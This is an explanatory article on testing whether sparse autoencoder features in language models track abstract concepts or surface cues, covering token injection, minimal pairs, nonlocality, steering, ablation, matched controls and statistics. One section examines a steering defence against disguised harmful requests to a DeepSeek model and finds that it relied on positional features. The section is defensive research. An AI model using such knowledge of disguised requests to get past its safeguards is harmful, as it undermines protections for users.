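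The highest-activation rule can substantially affect such results. In a further check on one of the token-by-token SAEs, the researchers instead averaged the activations over 128-token chunks and recalculated the cutoff. The backtracking feature's rejection rate for cue-only passages rose by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate for the original passages fell by 31. Many of its false positives and many of its correct detections had depended on a single word in the passage. Averaging might also remove some of the false positives in Ma and colleagues' study, but the features would probably miss more reasoning too.

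### Sentences that differ by one word

A researcher can compare two nearly identical sentences instead of comparing reasoning traces with web text. Grammar suits this because changing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie", from a public collection of such *minimal pairs* called BLiMP. The two sentences share a subject, a style and nearly all their words, so none of these can explain a difference in activation.

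In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used these pairs to look for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They tested 13 kinds of grammatical rule in six models, from GPT-2 to the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. For each feature, they subtracted its activation on the grammatical sentence from its activation on the ungrammatical one, then averaged over all tokens and pairs. They took the features with the largest positive averages as candidates.

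They next removed the candidates' contribution (an *ablation*) and measured how likely the model then found each sentence. If the features detect grammatical errors and make the model treat the sentence as less likely, three things should happen:

1. Ungrammatical sentences become more likely, by more than after removing the same number of random features.
2. Grammatical sentences barely change.
3. The effect is greater on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones.

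The first result occurred for 6 to 13 of the 13 rules, depending on the model. The second and third were much rarer. Only one rule, in GPT-2, met all three conditions at the same layer with statistical significance, and no feature was a candidate for every kind of rule.

In a test of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 features made ungrammatical sentences about 30 per cent more likely and grammatical ones about 26 per cent more likely. Although these features were more active on errors, their effect had little to do with whether a sentence contained one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap in the small model Pythia-70M, where more features mark plural nouns than affect the form of the verb.

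Other results look more selective than the overall count suggests. For agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this car" and "this cars", the ablation made ungrammatical sentences about 20 per cent more likely and grammatical ones only about 5 per cent more likely. This still failed the second condition, because the small change in grammatical sentences differed significantly from the change after removing random features. It failed the third because Hardy and Padó's formula compares how likely the two sentences are after the ablation, so it also depends on which one was more likely beforehand. The grammatical sentences were still more likely under GPT-2, even though the ablation had raised the likelihood of the ungrammatical ones more. A better measure would subtract the change in the grammatical sentence from the change in the ungrammatical one.

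The way they selected candidates may also have missed good error detectors. If a feature has an activation of 5 on the wrong word in a ten-token sentence and is otherwise inactive, its average difference is 0.5. A feature that rises by only 1 on six tokens averages 0.6 and ranks higher, although it may just reflect that the rest of the sentence has become harder to predict. Hardy and Padó suggest other explanations for the negative result, including that more specific features have absorbed the error features, or that the information is spread across several layers.

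Minimal pairs remove most cues, but not all. The word "like" is unexpected after "Angela", so a feature for surprising words could respond to it without representing grammar. A grammatical sentence with an unlikely word, such as "Angela likes gravel", would help to distinguish this feature from one for grammatical errors, because only the feature for surprising words should be active on "gravel".

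## What the inside of the model adds: how much context a feature reads and what changing it does

Test inputs show when a feature is active, but not which earlier words activated it or whether it affects the model's output. Anyone with access to the model's weights can measure both. Gradients estimate how much each earlier token influences a feature, which helps distinguish a word detector from a feature that depends on a whole passage. Changing a feature's activation (steering) or removing its contribution (ablation) gives evidence about how the model uses it. But a feature can depend on a long passage without being abstract, and it can change the model's output just by making one word more likely.

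### How much of the text a feature depends on

A feature for the word "Error" needs only that word, while a feature for mistakes usually needs several words together. Lin and colleagues measure this difference with *feature nonlocality*. Suppose a feature has activation $z$ at some token. For that token and each one before it, they calculate how fast $z$ would change if the vector $x_t$ that represents token $t$ changed slightly, then square the result. Dividing by the total gives each token's share of the influence, and the nonlocality $H$ is the entropy of these shares:

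$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

If one token has all the influence, its share is 1 and $H$ is 0 bits. If eight tokens have equal influence, each share is 1/8 and $H$ is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. If one token has half the influence and eight others divide the rest equally, $H$ is 2.5 bits.

Lin and colleagues average a feature's nonlocality over its 32 strongest activations, using a window of 128 tokens, so the maximum is 7 bits. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" had a nonlocality of about 1 bit, which is equivalent to two equally influential tokens. A feature for expressions of uncertainty had 5.1 bits, equivalent to about 34 such tokens.

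Nonlocality agrees moderately well with token injection. Across four layers of a DeepSeek model, features with higher nonlocality tended to respond less to inserted words (correlations of −0.39 to −0.46). In pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality 73 to 84 per cent of the time. But even in the layer with the best separation, the averages were close, at 4.71 bits for context-dependent features and 4.19 for token-driven ones, so no cutoff would classify single features reliably. Nonlocality correlated more weakly with the paraphrase robustness score (0.27).

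The measure needs no label, generated text or language model judge. It also ranks Gemma-2-2B's features in much the same order on encyclopaedia articles, maths problems and Python code, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.92. In Llama-3-8B the average correlations were only 0.40 to 0.61, so a feature's score there depends more on which texts are used.

Reach is different from abstraction. A feature that is active after the tenth comma in a paragraph depends on a lot of text but represents nothing abstract. A feature for errors in code may need only the three tokens of "1/0", which give a nonlocality of at most 1.6 bits. Features with similar labels can also have very different reach. Lin and colleagues describe two features about beauty, one active on the word itself and the other on a description of a beautiful scene. In their data, another feature labelled as conditional language had a nonlocality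 of 1.4 bits, far below the 5.1 bits of the uncertainty feature.

Each token's influence is often more informative than the entropy. If a feature activates on the salty version of "Trial and Error Bread", most of the influence should come from "cup" and "salt" if it tracks the mistake, and from the title if it tracks the word "Error". A gradient describes only very small changes, so replacing the influential words and running the text again is a useful check.

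### A defence that depended on position

Lin and colleagues used nonlocality to examine 25 features that an earlier method had selected to defend a DeepSeek model against disguised harmful requests. The method picked features whose activations on a request's words differed most between its plain and disguised forms. Steering with these features made the model respond safely more often, which could suggest that they detect harmful intent.

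Of the 25 features, 21 had a nonlocality of zero. They were active almost exclusively on the first token of the plain request, where there is no earlier text to depend on. The disguise put other text before the request, so these features were inactive on the request, and the selection method counted this as a large difference. The other four depended on content. Lin and colleagues steered with each group separately and tested the model on 404 requests in both plain and disguised form.

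| Steering | Safe responses, disguised | Safe responses, plain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| All 25 features | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| The 21 positional features | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| The 4 content features | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| Random direction, as strong as the 21 | 63.0% | 94.3% |
| Random direction, as strong as all 25 | 77.5% | 96.6% |

The 21 positional features produced the whole benefit. However, one random direction achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement from all 25 features, so part of the defence seems to come from disturbing the model's activity in almost any direction. The positional features did much better than a random direction of the same strength, so their direction matters too, but nobody has explained why.

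A simple generated input could probably have exposed the problem without gradients. If these features respond to the start of a text, they should also be active on the first word of a harmless question about gardening.

### Turning the code-error feature up and down

Steering usually adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity, or fixes the feature at a chosen value. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at a large positive value on code without a bug, the model produced an error message. When they fixed it at a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly.

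These results fit the label "errors in code", and they show that the feature can affect the model's output as well as respond to its input. The first two would also fit a feature that just makes error messages more likely, because raising it would produce a message and lowering it would leave ordinary output as the most likely continuation. Rewriting the code is harder to explain this way, so it is the best evidence that the feature is connected to the bug itself, though the researchers describe this result as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

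Steering also gives little information about a feature's breadth. When the researchers set the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge. We would expect the same answer from steering a feature that represents only bridges. A researcher could test the breadth of the code-error feature by raising its activation while the model continues a recipe. If the recipe then contains a plausible baking mistake, the feature may represent mistakes more generally. If a Python error message appears instead, the feature's effect is probably limited to code.

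### Features that detect a word and features that produce one

A feature's effect on the output can be quite different from what activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both for a random sample of features in two Gemma 2 models. They first calculated which 20 tokens each feature's direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The *output score* is how much more likely the model becomes to produce a token from the list when the feature is turned up after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

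One feature had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score close to zero. Turning it up moderately did not make the model write about the concept "primary", and turning it up high made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Turning it up produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

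Few features scored highly on both measures. High input scores were most common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, but this doesn't mean they do nothing, because both measures rely on a fixed set of words and a feature for mistakes of any kind may have no such set. The measures are good at finding features tied to particular words but could easily overlook an abstract one.

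Arad and colleagues also found that choosing features by output score improves steering. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with scores from an earlier study. In their own experiments, selection raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (about 1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (about 1.2 times). Both gains are smaller than the reported improvement.

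In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's tests on Llama-3.1-8B. One coffee feature was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Both what activates this feature and what it does seem to depend on the letters "coff".

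The test on the funeral sentence applies steering to an input from outside the original category. On a sentence about breakfast, turning the feature down would presumably have removed coffee and seemed to confirm the label. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences failed in a similar way. It was active on photographic exposure, and turning it down kept the model from using the word "exposure" in a sentence about cameras.

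Other results are harder to interpret. Turning up a tennis feature changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. Ronge and colleagues treat this as a failure of precise steering, but a good tennis feature could behave this way. Suppose the model's scores for baseball, soccer and tennis start at 5, 4.5 and 2, and each unit of steering adds 1 to soccer and 3 to tennis. At a strength of 1 the scores are 5, 5.5 and 5, so the model answers soccer. At 2 they are 5, 6.5 and 8, so it answers tennis. Recording the probability of every answer would show tennis rising steadily, which can't be seen in the generated text.

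A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" is more doubtful, because the model named the American robin at all three steering strengths tested. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and fixed the random seed, so their study shows that such failures occur but not how common they are. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a stricter rule that accepts an effect only if it appears both in the model's most likely output and with random sampling. The paper also treats effect sizes with caution, because steering can push the model's activity outside its normal range.

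### Steering and test scores

The obvious way to test a reasoning feature is to amplify it and see whether the model solves more problems. Ma and colleagues tried this with their three highest-ranked maths features in one layer of Gemma-3-12B. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation, then tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

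| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

None of the features helped. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Two of the steered scores are below that, probably because the steering damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. Steering a real reasoning feature at that strength could do the same. Ma and colleagues say that steering is not a reliable test here, since simple changes in wording can also raise benchmark scores.

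An improvement can be just as hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues amplified the 20 per cent of a DeepSeek model's features with the highest nonlocality, and its score on a set of maths problems rose from 86.5 to 91.1 per cent. Amplifying the same number of random features raised it to 90.1 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the choice of features. In two other models, steering with high-nonlocality features lowered scores.

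### Reading a setting without using it

A feature can closely track a behaviour without controlling it. One developer fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on prompts that specified a personality with numbers, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some SAE features tracked the neuroticism number with correlations of around 0.9, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality.

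The developer then built a separate direction by contrasting anxious text with calm text, and this direction did change how neurotic the model sounded. The 32 features most aligned with it included 11 of the features that distinguished anxious from calm text, but none of the number-tracking features. The number-tracking features probably represented the quantity in the prompt rather than neuroticism.

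This is a useful warning against mistaking correlation with a setting for control, but the model had barely learned to follow the setting. Across 90 responses, the requested level of neuroticism had almost no correlation with the level expressed (−0.015). If the number has little effect on the model's output, we shouldn't expect features that track it to control the behaviour. The separation between detecting and steering wasn't universal either. For refusing requests, 13 of the 32 features most aligned with an effective steering direction were also among those that detected harmful prompts.

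### Why activations don't determine effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that a record of the model's activity and output on some prompts generally doesn't determine what an intervention will do, even if the record has no errors. A shortage of data therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between detecting and controlling.

Two prompts are enough to see why. Suppose they produce the activity vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the model's outputs are 1 and 3. The output could be the first number, $F(x) = x_1$, but it could equally be

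$$F_t(x) = x_1 + t\,x_2$$

for any value of $t$, because the second number is zero on both prompts. Now steer by adding 1 to the second number. The output changes by $t$, which could be large or small, positive or negative. No correlation or other statistic from the two prompts can determine $t$, since every value of $t$ produces the same data.

The general proof applies whenever the average change an intervention makes isn't a linear combination of the differences between the observed activity vectors. This is common because the vectors have thousands of numbers. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so their differences spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside that span.

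In another of their examples, two numbers are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. Two SAE features could be in the same position if both are active on every Python error and later layers use only one of them. A generated text that activates one feature without the other can show which one the output follows. Adding more texts that activate both would not help.

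The proof doesn't prevent a researcher with access to the model from finding the answer. The gradient of the output gives the effect of a small change to the activity directly:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\right]$$

Here $\Delta(h)$ is the change that the intervention makes to the activity $h$, $F$ is the model's output, and the average is over prompts. In the example above, the change is (0, 1) and the gradient is (1, $t$), so $\alpha$ is $t$.

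Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with a *linear probe*, which predicts a feature's effect from how the output varies with the feature across prompts. They used four models and eleven tasks, including factual questions and simple arithmetic. For features selected by an activation-based method, the median effect of steering according to the gradient was 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the effect the probe predicted, depending on the model. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent.

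The probe's results look worse than guessing partly because of the design. It read only the final token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects. The large gap in size is therefore more convincing than the very low success rate.

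One example illustrates how the difference affects the choice of features. In a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that the activation-based method ranked first barely changed this, but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it is not independent evidence.

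The gradient was still fairly accurate when the researchers steered by a feature's maximum activation, but at five times that amount it was badly wrong for most features. Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum to make Claude identify as the bridge. Measuring effects at that strength requires running the steered model.

### What removing a feature can establish

Ablation avoids the extreme values that steering often uses, but it can make a feature look unimportant when other features carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* gives this as a reason for preferring steering. Another solution is to ablate several features together.

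Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this in Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt assigned an arbitrary label to each of several pairs of words, and the model had to find one of the pairs in a list and give its label. They selected nine features that were active on almost all examples, whatever the words. Removing all nine reduced the model's accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine randomly chosen features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6 per cent, averaged over 20 such choices.

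This is strong evidence that the model needs the nine features for the task. The words were arbitrary, so no single word can explain the features' activity, but the layout of the prompt might. A researcher could test this by keeping the layout and removing the task, for example by including no matching pair in the list.

Hoang and colleagues also removed individual features in many contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. Features for operations such as copying were especially inconsistent, since the word to copy is different each time. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these still usually varied along several directions.

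An abstract feature can promote different words in different contexts. A feature for mistakes of any kind might promote an error message after faulty code, a correction after a wrong date and an apology after a misdirected letter. A feature that only promotes the word "Error" would have a much more consistent effect. Researchers should therefore test whether the effects make sense in each context, without requiring the same words every time.

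Ablation can also help decide whether the salty recipe is a false positive for a "Python errors" feature or evidence of a broader concept. A researcher could ask the model whether the recipe contains a mistake, then remove the feature and ask again. The broader label gains support if removing the feature makes the model less likely to report the mistake but barely changes its answer for the corrected recipe, and if removing other equally active features has a smaller effect. If nothing changes, the model may not be using the activation, or another feature may carry the same information. Removing the feature together with its closest matches would help distinguish the two.

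## Reaching a verdict: controls, sample sizes and a worked example

A researcher can run good tests on a feature and still reach the wrong verdict, for instance by choosing the activation threshold after seeing the results, or by treating twenty texts as if they gave a precise rate. Both faults are easier to avoid if the researcher settles the order of the work beforehand:

1. Write down the rival labels and what each one predicts.
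2. Write texts for the four combinations of concept and cue used for the bread recipes: both, the concept alone, the cue alone and neither. Choose subjects outside the original category, and keep the four versions of each text as similar as possible.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the activations to judge whether each text contains the concept and the cue. Replace faulty texts at this stage.
4. Fix the threshold above which a text counts as active, and the rule for combining its token activations into one number.
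5. Run the texts through the model and count the active ones in each group.
6. Test the surviving label on new texts, from categories that played no part in forming it.

Judges have to rate the generated texts before anyone measures the feature's activation on them. Otherwise, a researcher may reread only the texts that contradict a favoured label, discarding the faulty ones but keeping equally faulty texts that support it. It also helps to mix in real examples and unrelated texts, as Tian and colleagues did in their blind ratings, to check whether the judges can tell good texts from bad.

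Any threshold is partly arbitrary. A quarter of the feature's highest activation on its original examples is a reasonable choice, but the counts at half the maximum are worth reporting too. If the verdict changes between the two thresholds, the label needs to specify how strong the activation has to be.

### A worked example with eighty texts

All the numbers in this example are invented. A feature's top-activating examples are Python error messages, with activations of up to 12. A researcher suspects it tracks mistakes of any kind, but it might just respond to the word "error". The researcher writes 20 short texts (recipes, furniture assembly instructions and walking directions). Each text has four versions, with or without a mistake and with or without the word "error". A version counts as active if its highest activation is above 3.

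| Version | Active, of 20 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake and the word "error" | 19 | 76% to 99% |
| Mistake alone | 15 | 53% to 89% |
| The word alone | 2 | 3% to 30% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% to 14% (one-sided) |

The first three are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ texts is active, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

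The last row has only an upper bound. A feature active on 14 per cent of such texts would be inactive on 20 in a row about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

If a mistake and the word *error* were equally likely to activate the feature, a gap as large as 15 versus 2 in favour of the mistake would occur about three times in 100,000. The label "the word *error*" is therefore very unlikely to be right, and so is "Python errors", since none of the texts is about programming. The results support a label about mistakes, at least in the subjects tested.

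The feature's sensitivity remains uncertain, because the true rate for mistakes without the word could be barely above half. It is also unclear whether the word helps. Adding it to texts with a mistake raised the count from 15 to 19, but the interval for that difference runs from −3 to 42 percentage points.

Other counts would lead to other verdicts. The table compares four invented results. The concept effect is the average rise in the activation rate when a text gains a mistake, and the cue effect is the average rise when it gains the word:

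$$E_{\text{concept}} = \tfrac12\big[(p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{cue}}) + (p_{\text{concept}} - p_{\text{neither}})\big]$$

| Result | Both | Concept alone | Cue alone | Neither | Concept effect | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | 19 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 80 points | 15 points |
| Cue detector | 19 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 points | 85 points |
| Mixed: either can activate it | 19 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 50 points | 45 points |
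| Mixed: it needs both | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 45 points | 40 points |

The two mixed features have nearly the same average effects but behave very differently, so the four counts are more informative than the averages. "Mistakes" would be a misleading label for the feature that either property can activate, because the word alone activates it about as often as a mistake does. The feature still carries information about mistakes, and a label that mentions both the word and mistakes would be accurate.

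Suppose the researcher gets the first result and writes 20 new pairs about sheet music, maps and football matches. If the feature is active on 14 of the texts with mistakes and only one of the corrected versions, the broad label has passed a test it could easily have failed. If it is active on only three of the texts with mistakes, it may track mistakes in instructions, which would cover recipes, directions and computer code. The researcher would need to test this new hypothesis on new texts.

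### Error bars for small and related samples

The usual 95 per cent error bar is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 2 active texts out of 20 it runs from −3 to 23 per cent, and for 0 out of 20 it has no width, even though 20 texts can't prove that the feature never activates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 items, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and it did worse with fewer. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95 per cent. The simulations concerned benchmark scores, but the same arithmetic applies to counts of active texts.

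Larger samples narrow the intervals slowly. Five times as many texts, or 100 per version, would make them a little less than half as wide. With the same shares, the interval would be 66 to 82 per cent for the concept alone and 6 to 17 per cent for the cue alone.

These calculations also assume that the texts are independent, which is a strong assumption for language model output. If the 20 texts are five variations on each of four stories, and results within a story have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 7 independent texts (20/(1 + 4 × 0.5)). When Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was accurate at every sample size. Writing 20 different stories is simpler than modelling the groups.

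### From test texts to ordinary text

The four rates don't directly give the feature's *specificity*, because ordinary text doesn't contain the four combinations in equal numbers. Suppose that 10,000 ordinary texts include 100 with a mistake and the word "error", 100 with a mistake alone, 1,000 with the word alone and 8,800 with neither. At the observed rates, the feature would be active on 95 + 75 = 170 texts with mistakes and 100 without, so about 63 per cent of its activations would be on texts with mistakes.

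But the true rate for texts with neither could be as high as 14 per cent, which would add about 1,230 false positives and reduce the specificity to about 11 per cent. So 20 inactive texts are far too few to show that a feature would work as an alarm. A dataset can easily supply more texts with neither property. If the feature is inactive on all of 300 such texts, the upper bound falls to 1 per cent, and the specificity in this example would be at least 47 per cent if the other rates are right.

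### One counterexample or a rate of counterexamples

A single valid counterexample refutes the claim that a feature is *never* active without its concept. It doesn't show how often the feature makes that mistake. Suppose that 5 per cent of the texts a model writes as potential false positives succeed. The chance that 100 such texts contain at least three successes is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\, 0.95^{\,100-j} \approx 0.88.$$

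A long search that stops at three counterexamples will therefore reject most features like this one, even though they are inactive on 95 per cent of texts written to trigger them wrongly.

This affects how to interpret the counterexample search by Ma and colleagues, which found no genuine reasoning features. The search could produce up to 50 potential false positives per feature and needed only three real ones to reject it. In 50 texts, a feature with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce at least three false positives 46 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent rate would do so 89 per cent of the time. So the search could, in principle, reject quite a good feature.

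The speed of the search suggests that this seldom happened. Most of the features with speed figures produced three false positives within the first ten texts. At a 5 per cent rate, the chance of that is only about 1 per cent, so the rates for most of these features were probably much higher. However, Gemini wrote these texts to activate the feature, and the rate on ordinary text could be far lower.

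A study that stops at a fixed number of counterexamples should at least report how many texts it tested. Dividing the counterexamples by the texts tested gives a rate that is a little too high, because the search always ends on a counterexample. If the third counterexample is the tenth text, this rate is 3/10, or 30 per cent, but an unbiased estimate is (3 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 22 per cent. A better method is to use the search only to find the kind of text on which the feature fails, then write a fixed number of new texts of that kind and count the failures.

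### Control inputs and control features

Some patterns come from the texts rather than the feature. If "error" is the cue, another version of each text should contain an equally unusual word in the same place. Ma and colleagues left this control out of their token injection test. Shuffled versions of the texts that contain mistakes, like the shuffled texts in the paraphrase robustness score, provide another check.

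The same texts should also be used to test other features that are active about as often and as strongly. If many of these features produce the same four counts, the texts with mistakes probably differ from the rest in some unintended way.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how useful matched controls can be. The researchers trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented when it was active. They took the 600 features with the strongest links and removed each one's contribution to see whether the model got worse at predicting that token specifically. Each feature had up to three controls from the same layer, with similar activity but linked to different tokens. Among the 405 features they could test, 45 per cent had the expected effect, compared with 0.5 per cent of the controls.

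The controls make it very unlikely that removing just any active feature would have had the same effect. The "concept" in this study is a single token, though, so a cue detector could easily pass the test. The result is good evidence for using matched controls, but it doesn't show that the features are abstract.

A test also needs a *positive control*, a case where the effect should appear, because a failure may mean only that the test is insensitive. The researchers removed directions that, according to gradients, should affect the chosen token. In the two layers of the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions but only 40 per cent of the selected features, so poor sensitivity explains little of the shortfall there. In one layer of the larger model, 93 per cent of the positive controls had the wrong relative effect, so failures in that layer are hard to interpret.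 In a test with generated inputs, newly written Python errors can be the positive control. If the feature stays inactive even on these, the texts may be too short or too odd to test anything.

The study also shows why it helps to write down the analysis in advance. The researchers fixed their plan before the first run with matched controls, which gave 46 per cent for the selected features and 7 per cent for the controls. They then changed the data splits, the definition of a concept, the ablation and the matching, and listed each change. Excluding 191 features whose tokens were too rare to test made a large difference, since counting them as failures would have reduced the 45 per cent to 31. Of the 191, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article. Most of the exclusions therefore depended on one article, which is the same problem as having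 twenty texts that depend on one story.

### Baselines with random parts

A stricter control replaces part of what the SAE or the model has learned with random values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values. In a third version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. These baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72.

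The third baseline is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction, which is large in a space of thousands of dimensions. The frozen versions are harder to dismiss, although training still adjusts the rest of the SAE around the random part. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model instead and found similar results for label scores.

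The four-text comparison should be harder for a random baseline to pass than a label test. A researcher can check this by running the same 80 texts through the baseline. If the baseline's features pass the comparison about as often as trained ones, the comparison is too easy.

### Testing many features at once

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because a standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after randomising its weights. Some components of the model's activity correlated with whether film reviews were positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations,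 but a random baseline is needed to identify effects that are well above chance and also appear in a random network.

False positives are a severe problem when testing SAE features. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 features, of which 50 track the concept. A test that detects 80 per cent of those 50 and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the other 950 will pass 40 good features and about 48 bad ones, so more than half of the discoveries will be false.

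The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th p-value is at most $kq/m$. With 1,000 features and $q$ = 10 per cent, it can accept 40 features only if the 40th p-value is 0.004 or less. The comparison of 15 with 2 in the worked example had a p-value of about 0.00003, so it would pass even the stricter Bonferroni correction, which requires 0.00005 or less here. Twenty texts per version can therefore be enough to detect a large effect among many features, though not to estimate its size well.

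Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used *knockoffs* instead, which allow for correlations between features. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A classifier receives the real features and the copies together, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

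$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature with no real connection to the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. The method selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

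Enkhbayar took the 512 features with the highest average activation from an SAE for Pythia-70M and tested them on 4,096 film review sentences labelled positive or negative. At a $q$ of 10 per cent, the method selected 129 features. At most 11 features could have had negative scores as large, since 12/129 is just under 10 per cent and 13/129 is just over.

The 10 per cent guarantee may not hold, because Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the activations followed a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 per cent of features carry no relevant signal, but a feature that does carry signal can miss the threshold for lack of data.

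For telling concepts from cues, the bigger limitation is that the method tests only whether a feature is associated with the label. A feature for the word "terrible" is associated with negative reviews, so selecting it would be a correct discovery. Seven of the ten highest-ranked features were active on more than half of the sentences, so they are unlikely to be specific to sentiment. Generated texts could make knockoffs more useful here. If "terrible" appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews, a feature for that word alone would no longer predict the label. Even then, as Guo and colleagues point out, controlling selection errors doesn't test the effect of intervening on the selected features.

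### Coincidences in a word list

Corrections for multiple testing can't fix a biased set of inputs. CharlesL, an independent researcher, compared SAE features of Gemma 3 270M on ten words for abstract subjects, such as "censorship" and "inequality", and ten for physical things, such as "limestone" and "volcano". Each word appeared in five prompts, including "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone". A feature counted as robust if it clearly favoured the same group of words in at least four of the five prompts.

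The physical words had 57 robust features and the abstract words had 18. Most of the 57 had sensible subjects, such as blood, astronomy and minerals, but about 30 per cent looked like coincidences in the choice of words. One seemed to respond to the letter "m", which several of the physical words contain.

Changing the prompt couldn't expose these features, because the 50 texts about physical things from the five prompts all used the same ten words. All the robust features were also active in Wikipedia sentences containing the target words, but this check reused the same words, and the researcher didn't confirm that the features still favoured the same group.

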